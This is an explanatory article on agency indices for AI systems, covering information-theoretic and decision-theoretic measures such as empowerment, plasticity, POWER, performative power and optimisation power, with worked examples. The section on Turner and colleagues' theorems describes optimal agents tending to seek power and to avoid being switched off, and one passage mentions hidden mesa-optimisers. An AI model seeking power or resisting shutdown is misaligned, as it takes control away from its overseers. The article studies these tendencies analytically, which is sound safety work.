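# Agency indices: measuring how much an AI system steers outcomes

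## What an agency index tries to measure

An agency index is a number, or a small set of numbers, that measures how strongly a system steers what happens around it. People who work on AI safety want such numbers because AI systems have moved from answering questions to taking actions, such as sending messages, spending money, and writing and running programs. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) argues that there is a "growing need to quantify and control" how much agency these systems have, since companies will probably keep building them despite the risks. Some proposals would set rules that cap a system's agency.

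A firm might use two AI systems. One writes replies to customers' complaints, and a clerk approves each reply before it goes out. The other sets the heating in an office block, and nobody has checked it since spring. Which system steers outcomes more, and by how much? Most people will answer quickly, but their answers will differ, mainly because they mean different things by agency and much less because they disagree about the two systems.

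The phrase "agency index" is not a term of art either. No published quantity seems to carry exactly that name. The closest is the "Agency-Risk Index" in *MI9* (2025), a framework for supervising AI agents while they run. An assessor rates a system from 0 to 3 on four criteria under each of three headings (autonomy, adaptability, continuity), divides each heading's total by 12, and averages the results:

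$$\text{ARI} = \frac{T_{\text{autonomy}} + T_{\text{adaptability}} + T_{\text{continuity}}}{36}$$

Each $T$ is one heading's total, at most 12, so the result lies between 0 and 1. Another index, the "AAI Index" in *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), lists the agent's worst test score in each family of tasks, such as memory or tool use. Outside AI, Seymour, Ferguson and colleagues (2023), in *User Guide on the Project-level Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index (Pro-WEAI)*, describe an index for people that covers intrinsic, instrumental and collective agency.

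In *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (February 2026), Staufer, Feng and colleagues list 30 deployed products but do not measure their agency. They do use agency to decide which products to include, requiring each to work with little oversight, pursue high-level goals over several steps, change its environment directly and cope with loosely specified tasks, but they decline to offer their own definition.

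### Four things people call agency

One quantity an agency index may try to measure is a system's capacity to influence outcomes. A school caretaker with keys to every room could flood the gym or lock out the staff, but on a normal evening he does neither. Another quantity is the influence a system actually exerts. A tree that falls across a railway line delays every train on it, although the tree had no capacity to produce a different outcome.

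Pursuing a goal is another distinct property. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, give the example of a Mr Jones who turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green. If the grass didn't need water, he probably wouldn't turn it on. They consider this dependence of behaviour on its consequences the most important part of agency. Operating without human involvement is a separate property, which even a washing machine has when it runs overnight.

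Philosophers already distinguish some of these. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. On the standard account, action involves intention, so the tree wouldn't qualify. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, profiles each system by its goal-directedness, its autonomy, and its abilities to affect the world directly, plan ahead and act for reasons. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) treats influence as a requirement for agency, so anything that cannot affect its environment is not an agent.

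AI companies define agents more loosely. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two of their definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A product could easily fit one definition and not the other, because OpenAI's concerns whether the system can work without a person and Anthropic's concerns who chooses the method.

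Neither of the firm's two systems ranks higher on all four counts. The heating controller runs alone and arguably pursues a goal, but it can only make the building warmer or colder. The letter-writer could produce any text, but it exerts little influence if the clerk rewrites most of its letters. MacDermott and colleagues note that the influence of language models also depends heavily on whether only the developers use them or millions of people do. Influence exerted therefore depends on the deployment as well as the software, so an index of it will change when the deployment does, even if the software stays the same.

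### Policies, outcomes and bits

Formally, researchers describe a system by its policy, which is a rule, possibly random, for choosing the next action based on what the system has observed so far. For the heating controller, "below 19 degrees, switch on; otherwise, switch off" is a complete policy. The outcome is the state of the environment after the system has acted, or whichever part of that state researchers choose to measure. Outcomes are usually uncertain, so researchers describe them with a probability distribution, which gives each possible outcome a probability. A baseline is another distribution to compare with, such as the building's temperatures with the heating off or with random switching. The choice between these baselines changes how large the controller's effect appears.

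Goals usually enter as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for better. An agent in this picture picks the policy with the highest expected utility, meaning the average over outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, restates the classical argument for the picture, a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. Anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four consistency conditions behaves as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. (One of the conditions forbids going round in circles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.)

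Uncertainty has a unit, the bit. The entropy of a distribution is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and for a fair coin it comes to exactly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right. Mutual information, $I(A;O) = H(O) - H(O \mid A)$, is the number of bits by which knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $O$.

Mutual information between an agent's choice and an outcome can be zero even when the agent fully determines the outcome. Suppose Anna puts a coin under a cup, choosing heads or tails equally often, and Ben lifts the cup. The mutual information between her choice and what he sees is 1 bit. If someone jolts the table and the coin turns over one time in ten, it drops to about 0.53 bits, which fits her weaker influence. If Anna always chooses heads and nobody jolts the table, she still determines what Ben sees, but the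 mutual information is zero because there is no uncertainty to reduce.

The main formal indices give her a score above zero, but they measure different things. Empowerment is the largest mutual information she could produce by varying her choices, which is 1 bit. Optimisation power compares the result with a baseline. If she likes heads, and a tossed coin would have given heads half the time, her optimisation power is also 1 bit. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better the goal "heads up" predicts her choices than chance does.

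Anna's zero is not just a quirk of coins. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) splits the predictability of an outcome $S'$ in two, with $S$ for what the system observed and $A$ for what it did:

$$I(S,A;S') = I(S;S') + I(A;S' \mid S)$$

The term $I(S;S')$ measures the environment's passive predictability, such as how well an observer can predict a cold afternoon from a cold morning alone. The other term measures what knowing the action adds to the prediction, and the paper identifies it with the agent's active causal contribution. That label seems too generous, because if the heating controller always follows its rule, anyone who knows the temperature it read already knows what it did. The action then adds zero bits, no matter how warm the controller keeps the building.

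Mutual information also has no direction. $I(A;O)$ equals $I(O;A)$, so a large value fits a system that drives its surroundings and equally one that merely reacts to them. *Directed Information* (2026) reviews a measure that goes through the interaction step by step and counts what the actions so far reveal about the next observation, beyond what earlier observations had already revealed:

$$I(A \to O) = I(A_1; O_1) + I(A_1, A_2; O_2 \mid O_1) + I(A_1, A_2, A_3; O_3 \mid O_1, O_2) + \dots$$

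*Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) calls this sum "realized outward influence", which marks it as influence exerted rather than capacity. A second sum measures the flow from observations back to actions, and Massey showed that the two add up to the ordinary mutual information. The term "directional influence" also appears in this literature as a loose description of what directed information captures, but nobody appears to have defined a quantity under exactly that name.

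### Observing and intervening

Directed information is still calculated from observation alone. *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* warns that measures of this family seem to ignore confounding, where a third factor drives both variables under study. Suppose an automatic blind comes down whenever the forecast predicts sun. Its movements help predict a warm room better than the room's past temperatures alone, so the directed information from blind to room is positive. It would be positive even if the blind were made of clear glass and blocked almost no sunlight.

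The remedy is to intervene. A causal model is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, plus a mechanism for each variable that determines how it responds to its causes. Intervening on a variable means replacing its mechanism with a chosen value or distribution and leaving the other mechanisms alone. In Levine's example, smoke is evidence of fire, but making smoke with a smoke machine need not make fire more likely. To test the blind, someone would raise and lower it at random, whatever the forecast, and watch the thermometer. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) proposes measuring influence in both directions this way, with randomised disturbances to the system and to its environment. The observer must first decide where the system ends and the environment begins.

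Interventions also help identify goals. For example, one could replace Mr Jones's lawn with a grass that needs less water, tell him, and see whether he waters less. The thermostat does badly on this kind of test. If someone wires its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it increases its output when the room cools, which makes the room colder still. Levine concludes that the thermostat pursues its target temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed, which no one could learn by watching it in normal use.

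### What makes a measurement good

A score has construct validity if it measures the property it is named for. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026) give an example from economics in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* When an index is a ratio, it can rise because the numerator grew, the denominator shrank, or both, and it is impossible to tell which from more data on the ratio alone. They ask publishers to disclose the denominators.

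Agency measures can have the same fault. Besides the split above, *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* defines a ratio, "bi-predictability", with the shared information on top and the total entropy underneath:

$$P = \frac{I(S,A;S')}{H(S)+H(A)+H(S')}$$

Suppose a system flips a light switch at random and the lamp follows the switch. Through a window, the system also sees passing cars, half of them red, which have nothing to do with the lamp. The numerator is 1 bit and the denominator is 3, so $P$ is 1/3. Bricking up the window raises $P$ to 1/2, though the system controls the lamp exactly as before. This is a serious objection to reading $P$ as the amount of steering, but not to using it as a measure of predictability.

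The best-known measure in this area is an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that the system completes about half the time. On software tasks, it has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster recently, reaching about sixteen hours by May 2026. However, it may measure skill rather than agency. Levine treats it as a way to track agency while a definition is missing, and points out that it involves no account of what a goal or a belief is.

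An index is reliable if it gives the same score with another rater or on another day. In the AI Agent Index, a second annotator reviewed every entry, and Staufer and colleagues resolved discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 fields, under 3%. Many of those fields were facts such as release dates and prices, so we shouldn't expect the same agreement on how much a system steers outcomes. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well chatbots support their users' agency, compares scores from four leading language models with 468 people's ratings of a subset of the answers. Such agreement is useful, but raters can agree because they share a mistake, and the paper discourages treating the test as an objective measure of agency.

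A score has predictive validity if it predicts something else that matters. A safety regulator, for example, might want to predict which systems will later do damage or go beyond their instructions. A score can have predictive validity and still lack construct validity. Shoe size predicts how well schoolchildren read, because older children have bigger feet, but it doesn't measure reading ability. A regulator might accept a score that is only predictive, as long as developers can't manipulate it.

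The type of scale also matters because it determines how the numbers can be used. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces Stevens's classification. An ordinal scale, such as mineral hardness or a league table, gives only the order, so the gap between first and second place may be small or large. An interval scale, such as Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin, length, or a count, has equal steps and a true zero.

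On an interval scale, "twice as much" has no meaning. For example, 90°F is twice 45°F, but in Celsius the same temperatures are 32.2 and 7.2 degrees, a ratio of more than four. *Measurement and Measurement Theory* remarks about comparisons like this one that science has little use for claims whose truth depends on the choice of scale. Utility has the same limitation, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem fixes a utility function only up to replacing $u$ by $au + b$ with $a$ positive. Doubling $a$ would therefore double an index built on raw differences in utility, with no change in behaviour.

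An ordinal scale is enough to say which of the firm's two systems steers more. People make such judgements without any formal scale. For example, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), the first edition of the register, left out systems without "a meaningfully higher degree of agency than ChatGPT-4o". Saying how much more one system steers requires a scale with at least equal steps, which must also have a true zero if the claim is that it steers twice as much.

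Bits are appealing largely because they have a true zero, but they are logarithmic. A system that can select among about a million equally likely outcomes has 20 bits, and one that can select among about a thousand has 10. Measuring in bits doesn't settle whether the first system steers twice as much as the second or a thousand times as much.

Some uses of an agency index don't require comparing different agents. *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that a theory of agency has to be quantitative so that people can tell when an attack has diminished an agent's agency, but that it makes no sense to ask whether a doctor has more agency than a lawyer. Detecting such a loss only requires a scale that works for one agent at a time. The firm with the letter-writer and the heating controller needs a single scale that works for both.

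## Agency as the range of outcomes a system could bring about

One scale that might fit both of the firm's systems is capacity, the range of outcomes a system could bring about, whether or not it ever does. The argument for it is mostly about safety. The letter-writer might, for example, also have the password to the firm's bank account because it once needed to look up refunds. If it has never made a payment, the password adds nothing to a measure of the influence it has actually exerted. But the password is still a risk, because a cleverly worded complaint might trick the system into paying out, or the next version of the model might behave differently, and in either case the system would already have the access it needs.

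Capacity also sets an upper limit on a system's influence, because it is a maximum over all the policies the system could follow. A record of past behaviour can't provide this limit. An assessor who can show that the capacity is small doesn't need to find out the system's goals. MacDermott and colleagues raise the related possibility that an agent's influence, together with properties such as how well it adapts, might put an upper limit on its goal-directedness or optimisation power.

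### Empowerment

The best-known measure of this kind is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv set out in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). They wanted a utility function that would suit any animal or robot, so that a designer wouldn't have to list the good situations for each one. Their rule of thumb is to keep your options open, other things being equal. For example, money lets people choose among more activities, high status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and having many moves available usually helps an Othello player.

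The definition comes from the theory of communication. A sender puts a signal into a line, noise may alter it, and a receiver sees what comes out. The capacity of the line is the largest number of bits per use that a sender could get through by choosing signals well. Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's actions as the signal that goes in, its own later sensor reading as the signal that comes out, and the world as the line between them:

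$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n}) = \max_{p(a^n)} \sum_{a^n,\,s} p(a^n)\,p(s \mid a^n)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s \mid a^n)}{p(s)}$$

Here $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions starting at time $t$, and $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading after the sequence ends. The probability of getting the reading $s$ after the sequence $a^n$ is $p(s \mid a^n)$, which depends on the world and the agent's body. The agent picks that sequence with probability $p(a^n)$, and $p(s)$ is the resulting overall probability of the reading $s$. The maximum is taken over all possible choices of the distribution $p(a^n)$. If the agent has only a hundred actions and they all lead to the same reading, the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the agent has no empowerment.

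A railway signaller has one lever that sends trains left or right. If the lever always works, her two actions lead to two distinguishable results, and her empowerment is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. If a fault swaps the two effects one time in ten, knowing the lever's position still leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about a train's direction. The trains' directions can have at most 1 bit of entropy, which happens when she uses both positions equally often, so her empowerment is $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits. It would be zero if the effects were swapped half the time, but 1 bit again if they were swapped every time, because she could use the lever the other way round.

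Empowerment is a causal measure because it takes a maximum over $p(a^n)$. A signaller with the faulty lever who aims four trains in five to the left produces only 0.36 bits of mutual information between lever and train, and one who always aims left produces none, for the same reason that Anna's constant choice of heads produced none. Both have an empowerment of 0.53 bits, since the maximum depends on what the lever does and not on their habits. As Klyubin and colleagues point out, capacity has the causal direction that mutual information lacks, because it assumes complete control over the input. That assumption amounts to an intervention. If someone sets the clear-glass blind freely, without regard to the forecast, its position no longer gives any information about the sun, and its capacity to change the room's temperature is near zero. An assessor who estimates $p(s \mid a^n)$ from ordinary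 logs loses this advantage, because the forecast then affects the estimate.

In simple worlds, empowerment can be calculated by counting the outcomes an agent can reach. Klyubin and colleagues put an agent on an endless grid where it can stay put or move one square in any of four directions. Its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of squares it can reach, which is $\log_2 5$ for one step, $\log_2 13$ for two and $\log_2 61$, or about 5.93 bits, for five. If the firm's heating controller can choose on or off each hour, it has $2^{24}$ possible sequences in a day, but a thermometer that shows whole degrees from 10 to 29 has only 20 readings, so the controller's empowerment over the final temperature is at most 4.3 bits.

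Counting outcomes weakens the safety argument, however, because bits measure how many outcomes an agent can tell apart and select, but not how much those outcomes matter. A railway signaller who can send a train to either of two platforms has 1 bit, and so does one who can send it to either a platform or a collapsed bridge. A small capacity guarantees that a system has few alternatives, which is reassuring only if someone has also checked what they are.

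### Influence in both directions

In the original definition the agent commits to all $n$ actions in advance and looks once at the end. Most systems look as they go. Capdepuy allowed for this in 2011 by replacing mutual information with directed information, which follows the interaction step by step. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, extend it further, so that the actions can come from one stretch of time and the observations from another. They write empowerment as

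$$\mathfrak{E}(\Lambda, e) = \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} I(A_{a:b} \to O_{c:d})$$

where $e$ is the environment, $\Lambda$ is the set of agents (in effect, policies) under consideration, and the subscripts mark the two stretches of time. Turning the arrow round gives a second quantity, which they call plasticity:

$$\mathfrak{P}(\lambda, \mathcal{E}) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} I(O_{a:b} \to A_{c:d})$$

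Plasticity measures how much an agent's observations could change its actions, taking the maximum over a set $\mathcal{E}$ of environments. A recorded station announcement has no plasticity, since it plays the same words whatever happens on the platform. Of the existing quantities, plasticity and empowerment have the best claim to the name "directional influence", because they use the same formula and differ only in direction.

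In Abel and colleagues' framework, an agent is a rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action, and an environment is a rule that does the same for the next observation. Swapping the labels "action" and "observation" turns each into the other. They prove that an agent's plasticity therefore equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. Their example is a game of poker in which Alice is Bob's environment and Bob is Alice's. The degree to which Alice's play influences Bob's is both her empowerment and his plasticity. If she wins more chips, she can make more kinds of bet, which gives her more influence and him more to respond to.

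They also prove that when one agent interacts with one environment, the sum of its empowerment and its plasticity over the same stretches of time can't exceed a ceiling, so a high value of one limits the other. The ceiling depends on how long those stretches are and how many actions and observations are possible. They illustrate this with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room the lever does nothing and a coin toss decides whether the light is on. The mouse has more control over the light in each room further right, and in the rightmost room the lever controls it completely. The mouse can learn the most from the light in the leftmost room, but in the rightmost room the light depends only on what the mouse does, so it won't find out if the odds of the coin change.

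The theorem holds for one fixed agent in one fixed environment, so both terms measure information that flows under the agent's actual policy. The two capacities can both be large, because different policies may maximize them. The theorem therefore does not imply that powerful systems must be unresponsive. Abel and colleagues add that the tension may disappear when the time windows differ, and that an agent could alternate between listening and acting.

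An agent whose policy involves no randomness always has zero realised empowerment, whatever its potential influence, for the same reason that the heating controller's actions added zero bits to the prediction of the temperature. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, give an example with two states and two actions, where the agent's actions matter in only one state. The policy they computed to maximise plasticity takes a fixed action in each state, and has about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment. The policy that maximises realised empowerment chooses between the actions with equal probability in one state and at odds of one to two in the other. It seems wrong to call the second agent better at steering just because it acts at random. Taking the maximum over policies avoids this result, which is a further reason to prefer capacity to the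 realised flow.

Plasticity, the mirror of empowerment, is zero for every agent in a fully deterministic environment, because nothing the agent observes could have been otherwise. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that this may look puzzling, and suggest measuring how observations influence an agent's memory or beliefs instead of its actions. The result is awkward for their speculation that a system is an agent exactly when both its empowerment and its plasticity are above zero. Under that definition, a chess program would stop being an agent whenever it played an opponent that always answered the same moves in the same way.

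### Power over goals and power over people

Two other measures of capacity put back some of what bits leave out. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from a view in philosophy on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They work with Markov decision processes, which are models with a list of states, a list of actions, and known probabilities for which state each action leads to. A reward function gives each state a number and stands for one possible goal. They define

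$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward that an agent starting in state $s$ could collect under goal $R$ by acting optimally. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change the reward for being there. It then averages over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of goals and rescales the result so that it stays finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

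If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state where the agent can either stay permanently or move permanently to one other state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With a free choice among $n$ states, POWER is $n/(n+1)$, so a hundred options give 0.99 and further options add almost nothing. Empowerment would be 6.6 bits for the same hundred options and would keep growing as options were added. Neither measure is obviously right. The hundredth option is worth little to an agent that already has 99, but it may be as much trouble as the first for a person who has to guard against all of them.

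The paper's main theorems show that, in many environments, the best policy for most reward functions keeps options open and avoids dead ends. Being switched off is usually a dead end. In Pac-Man, for example, most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states make it best not to walk straight into a ghost. This strengthens the case for monitoring a system's capacity, because systems with very different goals may all have reason to acquire more of it.

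POWER depends on the choice of $\mathcal{D}$, and a distribution that rewards only the dead end gives the dead end the most POWER. Turner and colleagues address this by shuffling which states get which rewards. They show that if one state has all the options of another and more, it has at least as much POWER under at least half of the shuffled versions. They concede that designers don't choose goals this way. The theorems also assume finitely many states and an agent that sees the whole state and acts optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the conclusions about power-seeking to any decision procedure that depends on the expected utility of outcomes. POWER has a more basic limitation as an index of a system because it is a property of the state, so a novice and a grandmaster looking at the same chess position have the same POWER.

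Performative power has the advantage that someone could measure it in a working business. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, wanted a way for competition authorities to assess online platforms without first settling which market a platform is in. They ask how far the firm could shift the people who use it:

$$P = \sup_{f} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\, d\big(z_i,\, z_i^{f}\big)$$

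There are $N$ users, and $f$ ranges over the actions open to the firm, such as deploying a new recommendation algorithm. The data point $z_i$ describes user $i$ now, $z_i^f$ describes the same user if the firm takes action $f$, and $d$ measures the distance between the two. The supremum is the largest average shift the firm could cause. For a video platform, $z_i$ might be the minutes a viewer spends each day on radical videos. If the action with the largest effect would add 10 minutes for half the viewers and subtract 4 for the other half, performative power is 7 minutes, although average viewing rises by only 3.

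An investigator does not need to know what the firm is trying to achieve or whether it succeeds. She can get a lower bound by measuring the effect of any single action. Hardt and colleagues show how to do this using existing studies of how the position of content on digital platforms affects what people consume. *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that the definition can also be used to measure the effect of something a firm has already done.

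The link to steering is quite direct. A firm that profits from predicting its users can learn to predict them better, or it can change them so that they become easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues prove that performative power limits how much the firm gains from the second method. In their economic model a monopoly has the most power, especially if it can treat each user differently, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes may have none. Capacity in this sense depends on whether people can go elsewhere, so the same software could score high in one market and zero in another. (The definition also considers one firm at a time, which leaves aside what many copies of a model might do together.)

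### Sorting agents in a maze

Each of these measures yields a number that an assessor could use to sort systems into grades of agency. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, sort systems this way using empowerment. Their agents follow active inference, a theory from neurobiology in which an agent has beliefs about the hidden state of the world and preferences about what it will observe. The agent chooses actions that serve those preferences or reduce its uncertainty.

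The test is a simplified T-maze. One arm holds cheese and the other gives a shock. The cheese is equally likely to be in either arm, and a cue at the bottom of the maze shows which one. The agent can go left, go right or visit the cue, and it can observe cheese, a shock, or an arrow pointing left or right. An agent that enters either arm can't leave, so it makes the same observation forever. The best plan is to visit the cue and then collect the cheese.

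At the start the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. It has three actions, but going left and going right both lead to an even chance of cheese or shock, so to the agent they are equivalent. Wilson and colleagues call this intermediate agency. In a trap, all three actions lead to the same observation, and empowerment is 0 bits. After the agent visits the cue, each action leads to a different, predictable observation, and empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or 1.585 bits, the most that three actions allow. Wilson and colleagues conclude that exploring increases an agent's empowerment, because the better it understands its surroundings, the more it can control.

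The three grades come from stages in one simulated agent's progress through a maze, not from three different AI systems. Even a very sophisticated agent would score zero if it had fallen into the trap. The score also depends on whose knowledge is used to calculate it, since the cue changes what the agent knows but not the maze itself. A spectator who already knew where the cheese was would predict a different observation for each action and calculate 1.585 bits before the agent had moved.

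Wilson and colleagues also acknowledge that empowerment is at its maximum from the first step in a standard software version of the maze. That version reports position, reward and context separately, which makes 24 possible observations, so every action leads to a different one. They built a smaller maze to avoid this, and suggest counting only the observations that an agent has preferences about. They also propose matching the means of control to an agent's grade, with physical constraints for agents graded zero and social or normative ones for agents with the highest grade. The maze provides no evidence for that proposal because the experiment didn't include any attempt to control the agents.

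Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, rates a system as more agentic the closer its reward function is to that of an ideal agent. The ideal agent balances empowerment against curiosity, the pursuit of situations it predicts badly. To score a real system, one works out which reward function its behaviour would maximise, converts that function and the ideal agent's to a standard form using STARC, an existing method for comparing reward functions, and measures the distance between them. Kapelko intends the measure to detect mesa-optimisers, which are goal-seeking processes that arise inside a trained model without anyone intending them. He reports no experiment and grants that his definition of an agent rests on "rather weak formal grounds". His central formula also mistakenly adds empowerment to a quantity that the ideal agent minimises,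 so unless the weight on empowerment is negative, the ideal agent will try to become helpless. The ideal agent, and therefore the distance from it, remains undefined until someone corrects the sign and specifies the weights.

### Wants, sensors and computation

Critics first object that capacity measures ignore what a system wants. The school caretaker who would never flood the gym scores the same as one who plans to flood it tonight. MacDermott and colleagues list influence as only one of eight dimensions of agency. Defenders can reply that a caretaker's wants change and are harder to check than which keys the caretaker holds, and that including wants in the formula makes the measure worse. Wilson and colleagues use an example from their co-author Polani, one of the inventors of empowerment, about a footballer who has the ball in front of an open goal. He could kick it anywhere, but he prefers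 scoring so strongly that only one option is left, and his "actual" empowerment falls. Similarly, the agent in the maze that always heads for the cue and then the cheese has an actual empowerment of zero. An index that gives a system a lower agency score for being determined is no use for safety. The sensible response is to score capacity and the pursuit of goals separately.

The dependence on sensors is more troublesome. Klyubin and colleagues added a box to their grid world that the agent could push. When the agent could see the box, its five-step empowerment was 5.93 bits far from the box and up to 7.79 bits near it, because there it could control the box's position as well as its own. When the agent couldn't see the box, its empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, although it could still push the box. Similarly, if an industrial system poisoned a river without monitoring the water, its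 empowerment would not reflect the effect on the fish.

That is a fair criticism of empowerment as originally defined, because it was meant to be a quantity an animal could use to guide itself, but the criticism is weaker against capacity in general. An assessor can keep the formula and replace the agent's sensors with measurements of whatever outcomes she cares about. Performative power already works this way, since the investigator decides which facts about users go into $z_i$. The result then depends on the assessor's choice of outcomes, so two assessors who choose differently will get different numbers for the same system.

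The horizon $n$ has a similar effect. In a ten-by-ten maze that Klyubin and colleagues tested, empowerment ranged across the squares from 1 to 2.32 bits for one step and from 4.50 to 6.41 bits for ten. A square at a junction of short dead ends has relatively high empowerment over one step but relatively low empowerment over ten, so changing the horizon can change which of two squares ranks higher. A regulator could fix $n$ by convention, but a short horizon would miss slow plans and a long one takes a lot of computation.

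The amount of computation grows very quickly with the number of steps. With five actions there are 3,125 sequences of five steps, about 9.8 million of ten, and about 95 trillion of twenty. Efficient algorithms exist for finding the capacity of a channel, but they need the probability of every reading after every sequence. Directed information is no easier to compute. Abel and colleagues leave efficient estimators to future work. Lucas and Precup call it very difficult to optimise directly, and their substitute at first requires a search through $|A|^{|S|}$ combinations at each step, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states that might come next. They reduce the search by discarding hopeless combinations early, but their largest test was a grid of 35 squares. They also found that policies with equally good scores on their equation differed in total plasticity, so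 the equation doesn't quite match the definition.

Even if nobody needs the exact figure, the safety argument depends on an upper bound on a system's capacity. Tests provide only a lower bound, as a single measured action does for performative power. What an assessor gets a system to do in a test can show that it is able to do something alarming, but not that it is unable to do anything worse.

An upper bound is easy to calculate without an experiment, because a system can't select among more outcomes than it has sequences of actions. This works well for the heating controller, where one on-off decision carries at most 1 bit. For the letter-writer, the bound is too loose to be useful. If it composes a letter of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, it has $10^{500}$ possible letters, and the bound is about 1,661 bits. But nearly all of those letters are gibberish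 that the clerk would throw away. To get a useful figure, an assessor would have to know which letters the clerk would approve and what each would lead a customer to do.

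## Agency as how far a system moves outcomes from a baseline

An assessor who can't list everything the letter-writer might cause can still measure how outcomes change when it runs. If most complaints used to end with an angry customer and most now end with a satisfied one, something steered the outcomes, and a larger change indicates stronger steering. On this view, an agent is something that makes otherwise unlikely outcomes happen because it prefers them.

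Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, gives an example in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He has no idea which way the friend will go at each junction, but he confidently predicts that they will arrive. He would predict the same if the friend lived across town and every turn were different. He only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight and can find the way. One reader replied that this is normal for any control system, since a thermostat set to 20 degrees makes a room's temperature predictable even when nobody can predict when the heating will switch on. This generality is useful for an index because the same idea applies to both of the firm's systems.

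### Optimisation power

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky defines a number that captures this. List the possible outcomes and rank them by the system's own preferences. Find the share of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system reached. Then take the negative logarithm of that share:

$$\text{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}{\text{number of all outcomes}}$$

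If a system reaches the second best of eight equally likely outcomes, two of the eight are at least as good as the one it reached, so the share is 1/4 and the optimisation power is 2 bits. The best outcome would give 3 bits and the worst 0. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, since shuffling letters at random would take far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

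MacDermott and co-authors collected this proposal and later ones in two posts on the forum LessWrong. Because outcomes are rarely equally likely, the earlier post, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), replaces the count with a default distribution $p$. The share becomes the probability, under $p$, of doing at least this well. In an example from the discussion below the post, a room would be tidy with probability 1/2048 if nobody put a tidying robot in it, so a robot that tidies it scores 11 bits. The post scores a policy by averaging the bits over the outcomes that the policy produces.

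The ranking of outcomes has to be the system's own, because two minds that steer very well may head for different destinations, whereas two that predict the world very well will make similar predictions (*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the If Anyone Builds It website). The ranking also can't be inferred from the result alone. If a coin lands in some jumbled sequence over 30 tosses, a mind that wanted exactly that sequence would score 30 bits, but Yudkowsky infers such a mind only if assuming it shortens the total description of what happens. The score also depends on when the assessor measures the outcome. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) notes that a preference order over states doesn't specify when the state should rank highly, so an investor who is rich after one year and bankrupt after five could get almost any score.

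### Counting how much better the outcome is

A ranking of outcomes doesn't show how much better one is than another. Alex Altair objected to this in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012), giving the example of two systems that reach equally good outcomes, each better than the same share of the alternatives. If one system missed an enormously better outcome, it seems less impressive, but both get the same number of bits.

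*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to repair this by weighting each outcome by its utility, measured up from the worst outcome:

$$\text{OP}_U(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\sum_{u(y)\ge u(x)} p(y)\,\big(u(y)-u_{\min}\big)}{\sum_{y} p(y)\,\big(u(y)-u_{\min}\big)}$$

The fraction is the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as $x$. The worst outcome contributes nothing to either sum, so the second best of three outcomes scores 0 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The formula was meant to score it higher in the first case.

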